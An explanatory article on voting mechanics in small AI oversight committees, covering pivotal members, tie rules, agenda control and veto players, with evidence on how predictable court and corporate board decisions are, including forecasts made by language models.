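# Pivotal members and predictability in small AI oversight bodies

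## How one member can decide a vote in a small body

An AI oversight body is a group with formal authority to approve, halt or advise on the development or use of an AI system. Examples include the boards of AI companies and their committees, outside ethics boards, regulatory commissions and panels that advise governments. Many of these groups have between four and twelve members. One absence or change of mind often alters the result in a group of five, but rarely does in a legislature of several hundred. The outcome of a review can therefore depend on who holds a seat, how many votes a proposal needs and what happens in a tie, as well as on the evidence about the AI system.

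The theory of such votes, most of which requires only counting, is much older than AI. Condorcet and Borda, two French noblemen of the eighteenth century, worked out its first results. Later scholars forgot these results until Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered them in 1884. They were forgotten again until the economist Duncan Black gave them a lasting form in 1948, as Vlek recounts in *Duncan Black* (2009).

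### Quotas, ties and empty seats

Suppose a committee of five must decide whether a company may release a new AI model. It needs three votes to pass a proposal (its quota) and three members present for a vote to count (its quorum). If a proposal falls short of the quota, for example on a tie, a default outcome applies. A tie blocks the release under an approval rule, which requires the committee to approve a release, but allows it under a halting rule, which lets a release go ahead unless the committee votes to stop it.

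A member is pivotal if changing their vote, with all other votes unchanged, would change the result. If the committee approves a release by three votes to two, each of the three members in the majority is pivotal and neither dissenter is. A 3–2 decision therefore has three deciding votes. Singling out one of them requires more information, such as that two of the members had made up their minds months earlier while the third wavered.

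With all five members present and voting, no tie can occur and the two rules produce the same result. When members are absent, the result can depend on how the quota is worded. If the quota is a majority of those present, three members make a quorum and two of them can carry a motion. If the quota is three of the five seats, an absence has the same effect as a vote against the motion. An absent member therefore in effect votes to block under an approval rule and to release under a halting rule. A recusal, a member's withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict of interest, has the same effect as an absence.

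When a parliament requires a majority of all its members, absences make motions harder to pass. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) calculated that a motion needs two thirds of those present if a quarter of the members are away, three quarters if a third are away, and everyone if half are away. In general, when a share *a* of the members is missing, the motion needs more than ½ ÷ (1 − *a*) of the rest. To reduce this problem, the leaders of the European Parliament concentrated floor votes on Wednesdays, when attendance was best. In a committee of five with a fixed quota of three, a motion needs three of the four remaining votes if one seat is empty, and all three remaining votes if two are empty. A member who votes against every motion has much the same effect as an empty seat, since the three votes must then come from the other four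 members.

### Four members and five

A worked example shows how much a single seat can matter. Suppose each member, independently of the others, favours halting a given release with probability 0.4, and any motion needs three votes. In a five-member body the release stops if three, four or five members favour halting:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.2304
- exactly four: 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.0768
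- all five: 0.4⁵ = 0.0102

The first number in each product is the number of ways to choose the members who favour halting. For example, there are ten ways to choose three people out of five. The sum is 0.317 under either rule, because whenever fewer than three members want to halt, at least three want to release.

If one member leaves and the quota stays at three, a halting rule stops the release only if three or four of the four remaining members favour halting, which has probability 4 × 0.4³ × 0.6 + 0.4⁴ = 0.1536 + 0.0256 = 0.179. Under an approval rule, two members are enough to stop the release, because the other two cannot supply three votes for it. A 2–2 split has probability 6 × 0.4² × 0.6² = 0.346, so the total probability of stopping the release under this rule is 0.179 + 0.346 = 0.525.

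| Body and rule | Members who must favour halting | Probability that the release stops |
|---|---|---|
| Five members, either rule | three or more | 0.317 |
| Four members, halting rule | three or more | 0.179 |
| Four members, approval rule | two or more | 0.525 |

The same four people, with the same opinions, are almost three times as likely to stop a release if it needs their approval as they are if it goes ahead unless they vote to halt it. A vacancy on the five-member body therefore makes it much stricter under the approval rule and much laxer under the halting rule. For a committee of four or five, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, deciding how to treat ties is a substantive choice about risk.

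A member of the five-member body is pivotal exactly when the other four split two against two, so the probability that any given member is pivotal is also 0.346. The five-member body's 0.317 chance of halting equals the four-member body's 0.179 chance plus the 0.346 chance of a tie multiplied by the 0.4 chance that the fifth member votes to halt. Over many such votes, the five-member body would divide 3–2, in one direction or the other, 58 per cent of the time.

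This influence shrinks quickly as the body grows. With the same probability of 0.4 and simple majority rule, a member of an eleven-member body is pivotal with probability 0.20, and a member of a 101-member body with probability 0.01. Even if opinion in the 101-member body were evenly divided, the probability would be only 0.08.

### When members follow one another

The weakest assumption in the example is that members vote independently. Members of a committee read the same briefing, hear the same executives and talk to each other. The consequences depend on why they agree.

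Suppose first that one member, B, always votes the same way as another member, A, while the other three vote independently. The probability that the committee halts rises only slightly, from 0.317 to 0.352, but influence shifts much more. When A changes sides, B does too, and the result changes unless the other three members are unanimous. A's choice therefore decides the result with probability 0.72, about twice the 0.346 when all five members were independent. Each of the three independent members is now pivotal with probability only 0.24. The formal definition of a pivotal member doesn't capture A's gain, because it holds all other votes fixed and B's vote changes with A's.

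In the extreme case, four members follow a respected chair on everything, so every vote is 5–0. No member is ever pivotal in the formal sense, because changing one vote alone would not change the result, but the chair still decides every case.

Members can also agree because they respond to the same evidence. Suppose half of all releases look alarming and half look routine, and each member favours halting an alarming release with probability 0.7 and a routine one with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.4. The committee now stops 84 per cent of the alarming releases and under 1 per cent of the routine ones, or 42 per cent overall. The chance that a given member is pivotal falls to 0.157, less than half its value under independence, because most votes are lopsided. The gap between the four-member rules also shrinks to 0.157, so the rule for ties matters less when the evidence is clear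 and members heed it.

Copying and shared evidence can produce similar voting records but affect the quality of decisions differently. Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) describes a group facing a yes-or-no choice in which each member has some probability of picking the better option. If that probability is 0.7 for each of five independent members, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If four of the five copy the fifth, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one member deciding alone.

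### Unequal votes

On some bodies, as among shareholders, votes have different weights, but these weights are a poor guide to influence. Two indices from game theory, both calculated from the voting rules alone, measure it better.

The Banzhaf index is based on all winning coalitions, which are sets of voters whose combined weight meets the quota. A voter is critical in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that voter. A voter's index is the number of coalitions in which that voter is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters. The Shapley–Shubik index is based on every order in which the voters could join a coalition one by one. In each order, one voter brings the combined weight up to the quota, and a voter's index is the fraction of orders in which that voter does so.

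Suppose three holders, A, B and C, have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the votes, and a motion needs more than 50 per cent to pass. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. A member is critical if the coalition would lose without it. Both members are critical in AB and AC, but only A is critical in ABC. A is therefore critical three times and B and C once each, which gives Banzhaf indices of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The Shapley–Shubik index instead counts how often each holder completes a majority across the six orders in which the three can join. B completes it in the order ABC, C in the order ACB, and A in the other four. The indices are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so B has the same power as C on both measures, despite having 30 per cent of the votes to C's 20.

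Small shifts around the halfway mark have drastic effects:

| Votes of A, B and C (per cent) | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 30, 21 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 51, 30, 19 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

If A holds 49 per cent of the votes, any two of the three members can win together but none can win alone, so each has one third of the power. At 51 per cent, A can win alone and is critical in every winning coalition, so it has all the power and the other two members have none.

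In a five-member body with equal votes, both indices equal one fifth for each member. They depend only on the voting rules, not on what the members want, so an outsider cannot use them to work out which member to watch.

### The median member

When a committee's members are ranked by opinion from most cautious to most permissive, the median member is the one with as many colleagues on one side as on the other. Black proved that under certain conditions the committee will choose what this member wants.

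Duncan Black had committees in mind when he set out the median voter theorem in 1948. The passage from his paper in the forum comment *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* opens with a committee whose members may meet in one room or live scattered across a country. The theorem says that the median member's favourite option defeats every alternative if four conditions hold. First, the options must lie along one dimension, such as the number of months of testing before a release. Second, preferences must be single-peaked, meaning that each member has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Third, the committee must decide by simple majority, and any option can be put to a vote against any other. Fourth, the number of members must be odd.

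The proof compares the median member's favourite option, *m*, with any lower option, *x*, in a committee with an odd number of members. The median member prefers *m*, and so does everyone whose favourite is above *m*, because *x* is further from their favourite than *m* is. Together they make up more than half the committee, so *m* wins. The same argument, applied to the median member and everyone whose favourite is below *m*, shows that *m* also beats any higher option.

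Suppose the five members would ideally require 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 months of testing. Three months defeats one month with the votes of the members at 3, 6 and 12, and it defeats six months with the votes of those at 0, 1 and 3. If a new appointee who wants 24 months replaces the member who wants 12, the committee still chooses three months because the median is the same. If the replacement wants no testing at all, the members' preferences become 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6, and the committee's choice drops to one month. An appointment matters when it moves the median, and replacing one extreme member with another on the same side does not move it. Vlek notes that under these conditions no member or group can get a result they like better by voting against their real opinions.

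Each condition matters. If the member who wants 12 months leaves, the remaining four have two medians, at one month and at three, and a vote between those options ties 2–2. In Vlek's account of the proof, a chair breaks such a tie; if the chair has no casting vote, the default decides. A fixed quota of three has a related effect on a yes-or-no vote among the four. Under an approval rule, the three votes for release must include at least one of the two more cautious members, so the second most cautious member is decisive. Under a halting rule, which requires three votes to stop, the second most permissive member is likewise decisive. In an even-numbered body, the default therefore in effect selects one of the two medians. Raising the quota in an odd-numbered body also moves the decision away from the median member. If a release needs four votes out of five, the second most cautious member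 decides.

The theorem can also fail when one member's preferences have two peaks. Suppose a committee of three must choose between 0, 3 and 12 months of testing. The first member ranks them 0, 3, 12 and the second ranks them 3, 12, 0. The third thinks a thorough test is best and a token test worst, and so ranks them 12, 0, 3. Different majorities then prefer 0 to 3, 3 to 12, and 12 to 0, so every option loses to one of the others. If the committee votes on two options first and puts the winner against the remaining one, the option that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

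Such circles become common when there is more than one dimension. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, gives the example of three legislators who set the defence and social security budgets together, each preferring whatever lies closer to a personal ideal combination. Unless the three ideals lie on a straight line, for every possible budget there is an alternative that a majority prefers. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if no option is stable, every point in the policy space belongs to a single cycle. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to a much wider class of preferences. A sequence of two-way votes can lead from almost any starting point to almost any other, even to outcomes that every member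 likes less than some available alternative.

The theorem shows how far a determined chair could steer a committee if members voted sincerely and rounds of voting were unlimited, but real committees rarely stray that far. Later geometric work found that steering a sequence of votes towards the centre of opinion is much easier than steering it away. A higher quota also makes straying harder. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which no alternative can win the 64 per cent of votes needed to displace the average voter's favourite. Those conditions concern the spread of opinion across a large electorate, so the figure cannot be assumed to work for a committee of five, where it would mean four votes. Even in a small committee, though, a higher quota makes decisions harder to overturn and gives more weight to the default.

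Most oversight bodies avoid cycles more simply, by voting yes or no on a single proposal. Two options cannot form a cycle, but someone still has to write the proposal.

### Who writes the question

Agenda control is the power to decide which questions reach the body, when, and with what information. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) presents the standard model, which was developed with local school budgets in mind. An official who wants to spend as much as possible makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the voters. If they reject it, a fallback budget that the official did not choose applies, so they cannot hold out for the amount they would like best.

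The same logic applies to a release decision. Suppose access to a new model is measured on a scale from 0, no release, to 10, release to everyone, and management wants 10. The five members of the committee would ideally choose 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Each votes for whichever of two options is closer to that ideal, and votes yes if they are equally close. If proposals competed openly, the committee would settle on 4, the median. But if only management can make a proposal, and rejection means no release, the median member would accept anything up to 8. Management therefore proposes 8, the members at 4, 6 and 9 vote yes, and access is set at twice the level the median member wanted.

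A different fallback changes what management can get, even if everything else stays the same. If rejection would leave a small pilot running at level 3, management can get at most 5, the highest level the median member will accept. If the pilot already runs at level 4, no expansion can pass. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the proposer can extract from them. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may do better when officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the threat of a zero budget then disappears. Similarly, members of an oversight body may have less bargaining power when rejection ends the product than when it leaves a modest version running.

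Romer and Rosenthal also proposed testing their model on Oregon school districts, which could levy a certain sum without a referendum. That sum depended on what the district had spent in 1916. If the model is right, districts with a high 1916 base should spend less today, other things equal, than districts whose fallback is near zero. If competition between proposals always produced the median voter's choice, the 1916 figure should make no difference.

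The decisive voter in this model need not be the median voter. In one example, three voters judge a proposal for a new bridge. As the quality of the old bridge improves, the voter whose consent limits the proposal changes from the second to the first, then to the third, and back again. Inferring the pivotal member from a ranking of opinions is risky unless one knows what each member expects to happen after a no vote.

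The single take-it-or-leave-it offer is an assumption, and voters can do worse without it. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the proposer make further proposals, each adapted to whatever the last vote left in place. When proposals can vary in enough ways, the proposer gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the original default, even though the voters look ahead and she cannot commit to future offers. A rule on how often management may resubmit a rejected release can therefore matter as much as the quota.

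### Several bodies in a row

A release often has to pass more than one body. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a decision can take effect. Tsebelis argued that change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally. For example, if a release needs approval from two five-member bodies of the kind described earlier, and they vote independently, its probability of passing falls from 0.683 with one body to 0.683 × 0.683, or 0.466, with both.

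Extra veto players protect the default, whether or not it is the cautious option. If releases go ahead unless two such bodies both vote to halt, the chance of a halt falls from 0.317 to 0.101. Tsebelis declined to call stability good or bad because people who like the status quo want many veto players, while people who dislike it want few.

Adding a veto player does not always change the outcome. On the access scale, with no release as the fallback, a company board whose median member would ideally choose 3 will accept nothing above 6. If the board must agree as well as the committee, management has to propose 6 instead of 8. A third body whose median member would choose 5 would accept anything up to 10, so requiring its consent too would not change the proposal. In Tsebelis's terms, the other players absorb a veto player whose position lies between theirs, as 5 lies between the board's 3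 and management's 10. Three layers of review can have the same effect as one if the strictest layer already rules out everything the others would reject.

The order in which veto players act also matters. When one makes an offer and another can only accept or refuse it, the first picks the point it likes best among those the second would accept. Tsebelis used this to argue that the US Congress, which writes the bills, has more influence over legislation than the president, who can only sign or veto them. A committee that receives a finished release plan from management is in the same position as the president.

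Counting veto players is also useful inside a body. In a five-member committee where any three members can form a majority, no individual is a veto player, but if the same three always vote together and nothing passes without them, each of those three is a veto player. An actor who can choose between procedures can sometimes avoid a veto. When President Mitterrand refused to sign the ordinances of a right-wing French majority, the majority passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which did not need his signature.

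### Predicting a body and being checked by it

*The Setter Model* (Rosenthal 2012) lists what a forecaster of such votes must know: the preferences of the agenda setter and the voters, the rules, whether voters look ahead or simply pick the better option in front of them, and what information each participant has. Outsiders seldom know all of this about an AI company's committee, but their forecasts can still be compared with the base rate, which is how often a body reaches a given result across all its decisions. Predictability is how much better than the base rate an outsider can forecast a body's decisions from its members, rules and record. Researchers have measured it for courts and corporate boards.

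A forecaster who always predicts approval will be right every time about a body that approves everything. In the strict sense, however, the body's predictability is zero, because the base rate already gives a perfect forecast and knowledge of the members cannot improve on it. Such a body checks nothing, so high accuracy in forecasting a board's votes is no evidence that the board restrains anyone.

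Unpredictability is not a sign of independence either. The five members who each favour halting with probability 0.4, whatever the release, stop dangerous and harmless products equally often. An outsider can do no better than guess "release" every time, which is right in 68 per cent of cases. The committee that responded to shared evidence is a much better check, stopping most of what it should. It is also easier to predict, so a developer can plan around it. Someone who always guessed "release" would be right 58 per cent of the time, and someone who knew whether the release looked alarming would be right 91 per cent of the time.

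A body's effectiveness also depends on whether its decisions hold, which vote counts don't show. Its formal power is what the rules let it decide, and its effective power is what it can decide and uphold against opposition from staff, investors, management or government. If a committee votes 5–0 to halt a release and the decision is reversed within a week, it hardly matters which member was pivotal.

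Lopsided votes are the hardest to interpret, because a member can influence a proposal without being pivotal in the recorded vote. At 5–0 or 4–1 with a quota of three, no single member's switch would change the result, so nobody is pivotal. In the access example, management wanted 10 but proposed 8 because it knew that the median member would refuse anything more. If one of the two cautious members had voted yes for the sake of harmony, the record would show a 4–1 approval, and the median member's vote would look unnecessary even though it was the reason management cut the proposal. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a proposer who knows the members' preferences perfectly never loses a vote. A long run of approvals may therefore come as easily from a committee that management has learned to satisfy as from one that never objects. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the earlier drafts,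 the proposals that management withdrew and the releases it delayed before any member voted.

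## How well votes on courts and corporate boards can be predicted

Researchers have studied the votes of the US Supreme Court more closely than those of any other small body. Nine justices decide each case by majority, the Court publishes how each of them voted, and most serve for decades. Corporate boards look more like the committees that oversee AI companies, but they rarely publish their votes, so the evidence on them is thinner and comes from a few unusual sets of records.

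### Placing the justices on a line

Finding the median member of a body requires ranking its members. *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Martin and Quinn, 2002) ranks Supreme Court justices using only their votes.

Martin and Quinn give each justice a position θ on a line from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive), and each case two numbers, *a* and *b*. The probability that a justice votes to reverse the lower court is Φ(*a* + *b*θ), where Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. The size of *b* measures how sharply the case separates liberals from conservatives, and its sign shows which side is more likely to vote to reverse. The value of *a* sets the probability that a justice at zero votes to reverse. They estimate the positions and case numbers that best fit the recorded votes, letting each justice's position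 drift a little from one term to the next. They now publish scores for every justice since October 1937.

*Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term* (Epstein, Martin and Nelson, 2025) lists the scores for the term that ran from October 2024 to the summer of 2025. Sonia Sotomayor scored −4.19, John Roberts 0.33, Amy Coney Barrett 0.53, Brett Kavanaugh 0.56 and Clarence Thomas 3.11. In an invented case with *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 1, the probability of a vote to reverse is above 99 per cent for Thomas, 51 per cent for Barrett, 43 per cent for Roberts and close to zero for Sotomayor. Forecasters care so much about the justices in the middle because their votes are close to a coin toss, while the votes of those at the ends are nearly certain.

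The median justice can also be hard to identify, even with a full public record of votes. The computer generates thousands of sets of positions consistent with those votes, and the probability that a justice is the median is the share of sets in which that justice comes fifth. Some nine hundred recent votes left three justices with similar probabilities for the 2024 term: Barrett at 0.351, Kavanaugh at 0.340 and Roberts at 0.266. Neil Gorsuch was at 0.044. A year earlier, Kavanaugh's score was the fifth of the nine.

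A ranking of the justices is not enough to predict their votes in a new case. The method estimates *a* and *b* from those votes, so nobody knows either number before the ruling. Even a forecaster who knows exactly where each justice stands must guess whether the case will divide them along the usual line, along another line, or not at all.

### Forecasts against a constant guess

*Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model with legal experts at predicting cases in the term that began in October 2002. The model used six facts about each case: the court it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner claimed that something was unconstitutional. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 practising appellate lawyers, who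 each predicted only cases in their own field. They answered before oral argument, so they had roughly the same information as the model.

The model predicted 75 per cent of the case outcomes correctly, and the experts predicted 59 per cent. The experts' figure counts each person's prediction separately, and a vote among the experts on each case would have raised it to 66 per cent. The experts did slightly better than the model on the votes of individual justices, predicting 68 per cent correctly compared with 67 per cent.

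The two results are compatible because some votes matter more to the outcome than others. Suppose the Court reverses a decision by 5–4. A forecaster who misjudges one justice in the majority gets eight of the nine votes right but the outcome wrong, while one who expects a 9–0 reversal gets the outcome right with only five correct votes. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) traced much of the model's success to the five most conservative justices, whose votes it predicted better than the experts did. Sandra Day O'Connor, the pivotal justice of the period, was one of those five.

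In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) used a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each term's rulings from earlier terms. It correctly predicted 70 per cent of case outcomes and 72 per cent of justices' votes between 1816 and 2015.

How impressive such figures are depends on the base rate. The modern Court chooses its cases and tends to take those in which it suspects the lower court was wrong, so it reverses far more often than it affirms. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, calculated that always predicting "reverse" would have been correct in about 73 per cent of the cases in the 2024 term. He then ran the older models on the same term and compared them with FantasySCOTUS, a website where members of the public predict rulings, and a language model of his own.

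| Forecaster | Term | Votes right (%) | Outcomes right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruger and colleagues, model | 2002 | 67 | 75 |
| Ruger and colleagues, experts | 2002 | 68 | 59 |
| Katz and colleagues | 1816–2015 | 72 | 70 |
| Always "reverse" | 2024 | 65 | 73 |
| Ruger and colleagues' model, rerun | 2024 | 68 | 72 |
| Katz and colleagues' model, rerun | 2024 | 68 | 75 |
| The same, with only what was known at oral argument | 2024 | 68 | 73 |
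| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2024 | 81 | 76 |
| Stiglitz's language model | 2024 | 74 | 82 |

The older models barely beat a constant guess of reversal at predicting outcomes, or do not beat it at all. The random forest's small lead came from information that nobody has in advance, such as the date of the ruling, and it disappeared when Stiglitz removed that information. The comparison is only fair within a single term, however, because a constant guess of reversal may have done much worse in the nineteenth century than it does now. The 73 per cent therefore cannot be compared with the 70 per cent that Katz and colleagues achieved over two hundred years.

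The human crowd beat the constant guess by 16 points on votes but by only three on outcomes. Members of the crowd could read commentary and change their predictions until shortly before the ruling. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman had earlier collected over 600,000 such predictions from more than 7,000 people in *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*.

### Language models and rulings they may have read

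Stiglitz further trained Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, on about a thousand Supreme Court decisions from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case, the model received information drawn from the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. It gave a probability that each justice would vote to reverse, and a simulation combined the nine probabilities into a forecast of the outcome.

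The model's 82 per cent accuracy on cases is nine points higher than always guessing reversal would score. With fewer than sixty cases in the term, nine points is about five cases, and chance would typically move such a score by around five points. The 501 votes are stronger evidence, although votes in the same case are not independent. The model also correctly predicted 61 per cent of the votes to affirm, all of which would be missed by always guessing reversal. For anyone interested in whether a body will ever refuse, predicting the less common answer matters more than overall accuracy.

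Stiglitz also reports a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The model scored 0.17 on votes. He compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of reversal, but that forecaster is easy to beat. One who used only the base rate, giving every vote a 65 per cent chance of reversal, would have scored about 0.23. The model's score is roughly a quarter lower than that, which is a real improvement but much smaller than Stiglitz's comparison suggests.

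Language models may have been trained on the rulings they are asked to predict, a problem the older methods did not have. Haim and colleagues, whose work Stiglitz cites, gave several general-purpose models cases from the 2023 term, and the models predicted between 76 and 82 per cent of the outcomes correctly. The Court had finished that term by July 2024, so any training text from after that date may include the outcomes.

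Stiglitz's main safeguard was to train on nothing later than the 2023 term and test only on 2024. Many researchers instead train on a random portion of their cases, but then a model can learn how the court leaned in a term from some of its cases and use that to predict the others. Meta had released Llama 3.1 before the 2024 term opened. Some results could still have leaked in, because he used other, more advanced language models to extract the important features from the filings, and a model trained after June 2025 could have had those results in its training data.

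Answers can also leak through the documents. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examined predictions of UK Employment Tribunal rulings made from texts that sometimes hinted at the result. A model given only the hints, which made up 4 per cent of the features, did nearly as well as models given the full text. But removing the hints from the training material reduced accuracy only negligibly. The facts of a case were therefore informative too, but a high score alone could not have shown whether a model was using them. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a set of tests built from court registries in several countries, found no sign that models did better on decisions they could have seen in training. This check limits how much memory could have contributed but cannot rule it out.

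Asking about events that have not yet happened is safer. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which tries to detect leaked answers and includes Supreme Court cases among its tasks, uses questions settled after a model's training ended as its clean comparison group. In Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, run with The Economist, people and language models forecast pending cases.

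*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. All four models were released before the term opened. They predicted individual justices' votes with surprising accuracy, but much of that accuracy came from the Court's usual ideological alignment and little from analysis of the case. They also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Forecasters who know the members but not the question before them will tend to make the same mistake.

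### The median justice and the deciding vote

The latest complete term is the 2025 term, which ended in the summer of 2026. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* finds that Roberts was in the majority in 96 per cent of 57 decisions. City Journal, a Manhattan Institute magazine, counts slightly differently and gives 95 per cent for both Roberts and Kavanaugh and 92 per cent for Barrett. A year earlier, the median justice was almost certainly one of these three, so the median justice in the 2025 term was very probably in the majority in more than nine cases out of ten.

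This is less remarkable than it sounds, because 25 of the 57 decisions were unanimous, which puts every participating justice in the majority. Even the three liberals were in the majority in 67 to 73 per cent of cases. The 2024 figures from Epstein and colleagues show how much unanimous decisions raise every justice's rate. Ketanji Brown Jackson, the justice least often in the majority that term, was in the majority in 71 per cent of all cases but only 50 per cent of those with a dissent. Barrett's rate fell from 91 to 84 per cent and Roberts's from 96 to 94. A high rate also does not prove influence, since a justice who waited to see which side was winning and then joined it would always be in the majority without deciding any case.

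Pivotal votes were much rarer. Only seven of the 57 decisions (12 per cent) were 5–4, and nobody was pivotal in the other 50. If nine justices tossed coins, about half their decisions would be 5–4. Shared evidence explains part of the difference, since liberals and conservatives agree on the answer in many cases. Stable blocs explain another part, because a bloc of six on a court of nine can lose a member and still win. Sixteen decisions were 6–3, and in 13 of them the six Republican appointees outvoted the three Democratic ones.

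When the conservatives did divide, the members who broke away varied from case to case. Roberts, Barrett and Gorsuch joined the liberals to strike down President Trump's emergency tariffs, and Kavanaugh wrote the lead dissent (Fritze, 2026, *How the Supreme Court expanded Trump's power*). Roberts and Barrett joined the liberals to let states count mail ballots that arrive after election day. In the most frequent 5–4 line-up, which occurred three times, Roberts and Kavanaugh sided with the liberals and Barrett dissented. Someone who treated Barrett as the median and predicted outcomes from her vote alone would have been wrong in all three cases.

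A justice can be pivotal for a ruling's legal basis without being pivotal for its result. In the birthright citizenship case, six justices voted against the president's order, so no single switch would have saved it. But only five held that the order violated the Constitution. Kavanaugh thought it did not and voted against it on other grounds. Each of the five was therefore pivotal for the constitutional holding, which limits what Congress can do later. An oversight body that approves a release on conditions can divide in the same way, with a comfortable majority for the release and a bare majority for the conditions.

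### Colleagues on a three-judge panel

US federal appeals courts assign most cases to panels of three judges, drawn largely at random from each court's members. Each judge therefore sits with many combinations of colleagues, so researchers can see whether those colleagues affect how the judge votes.

The party of the president who appointed a judge often strongly predicts the judge's vote. Particle.news' *NYT Finds Trump-Appointed Appeals Judges Back Him 92% of the Time* summarises a New York Times review of more than 500 orders on the Trump administration's 2025 agenda. The administration prevailed in 51 per cent of cases. Judges whom Trump had appointed sided with it 92 per cent of the time, other Republican appointees 68 per cent and Democratic appointees 27 per cent. A forecaster who knew only the overall rate would do about as well as a coin toss, so knowing who appointed each judge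 greatly improves predictions in these cases.

Studies of appeal panels have found that judges influence one another. If we ignore that influence and assume that every judge votes at the average rate for their group, a panel of two Democratic appointees and one Trump appointee would side with the administration 44 per cent of the time. For a panel of two Trump appointees and one Democratic appointee, the figure would be 89 per cent.

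Richard Revesz's *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (1997) found that, in challenges to decisions of the US Environmental Protection Agency, the party of the other two judges on a panel predicted a judge's vote better than the judge's own party did. *Are Judges Political?* (2006), by Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and colleagues, found similar effects across many areas of federal law. Judges who sat with two colleagues from the other party voted more like those colleagues, and judges on single-party panels voted in their party's usual direction more often. On abortion and the death penalty, however, judges voted by party and their colleagues made little difference.

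In many areas of law, a panel of two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee decides differently from a panel of three Republican appointees, even though the two Republicans can outvote the Democrat. The lone Democrat may know something the others have overlooked, or may threaten a public dissent that would expose a weak argument, and the majority may compromise to avoid it. The majority also influences the lone judge. Writing a dissent takes work and annoys colleagues, so a judge who is sure to lose often goes along. The vote is 3–0 in both cases, so it doesn't show which side gave way. Similarly, a single cautious member of a permissive AI committee might make its decisions more cautious without winning a vote, or might just go along with the majority, and the tally would look the same.

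### Boards that almost never divide

Corporate boards divide much less often than courts. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) obtained detailed minutes of board and committee meetings, which outsiders hardly ever see, from companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Their own summary gives the number of companies as eleven, while a digest by the National Bureau of Economic Research gives nine. According to the digest, each company supplied a year's minutes from between 2007 and 2009, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings in total.

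The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3 per cent of issues, so someone who knew nothing about the directors and always predicted agreement would have been right almost 97 per cent of the time, far more often than any forecaster of the Supreme Court. Management presented only one option on 99 per cent of issues, which is very close to the take-it-or-leave-it proposal in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

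The same minutes contain evidence that the boards were paying attention. Directors asked for more information or a later update on 8 per cent of issues and took an initiative on 8.1 per cent. In 63 per cent of meetings they did at least one of these things or declined to vote with the chief executive. The percentage is higher for meetings than for issues because a meeting covers several issues. If the three kinds of action never overlapped, they would occur on 19.4 per cent of issues, and a meeting with five unrelated issues would include at least one of them about two thirds of the time.

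Companies with a state shareholder may not be typical, since their directors answer to a government as well as to a market. There is more evidence from China, where stock exchanges have required listed companies since late 2004 to publish independent directors' dissenting opinions. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that directors were more likely to dissent openly after the chair who had appointed them left. Dissent also tended to come in the sixty days before the chair or the director departed. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, found that directors with careers still to protect dissented more, and that dissenters went on to gain more seats on other boards.

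The Chinese findings suggest that directors' votes depend on their loyalties and prospects as well as their opinion of the proposal. If directors speak up mainly after a patron has left or when their own term is ending, some of their earlier yes votes probably hid doubts. Appointment and departure dates might be more useful for predicting such a board's votes than a ranking of the directors' views.

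That ranking is almost impossible to construct in any case, because the votes are nearly unanimous. The Martin–Quinn method separates two justices only through cases in which they vote differently. A board that takes fifty decisions a year and objects to 3 per cent of them may produce only one or two informative votes. If the same director is the only dissenter each time, the record distinguishes that director from the others but gives no way to rank the others. The member whose agreement management most needed is one of those others, and the record can't identify that member because they all voted yes every time.

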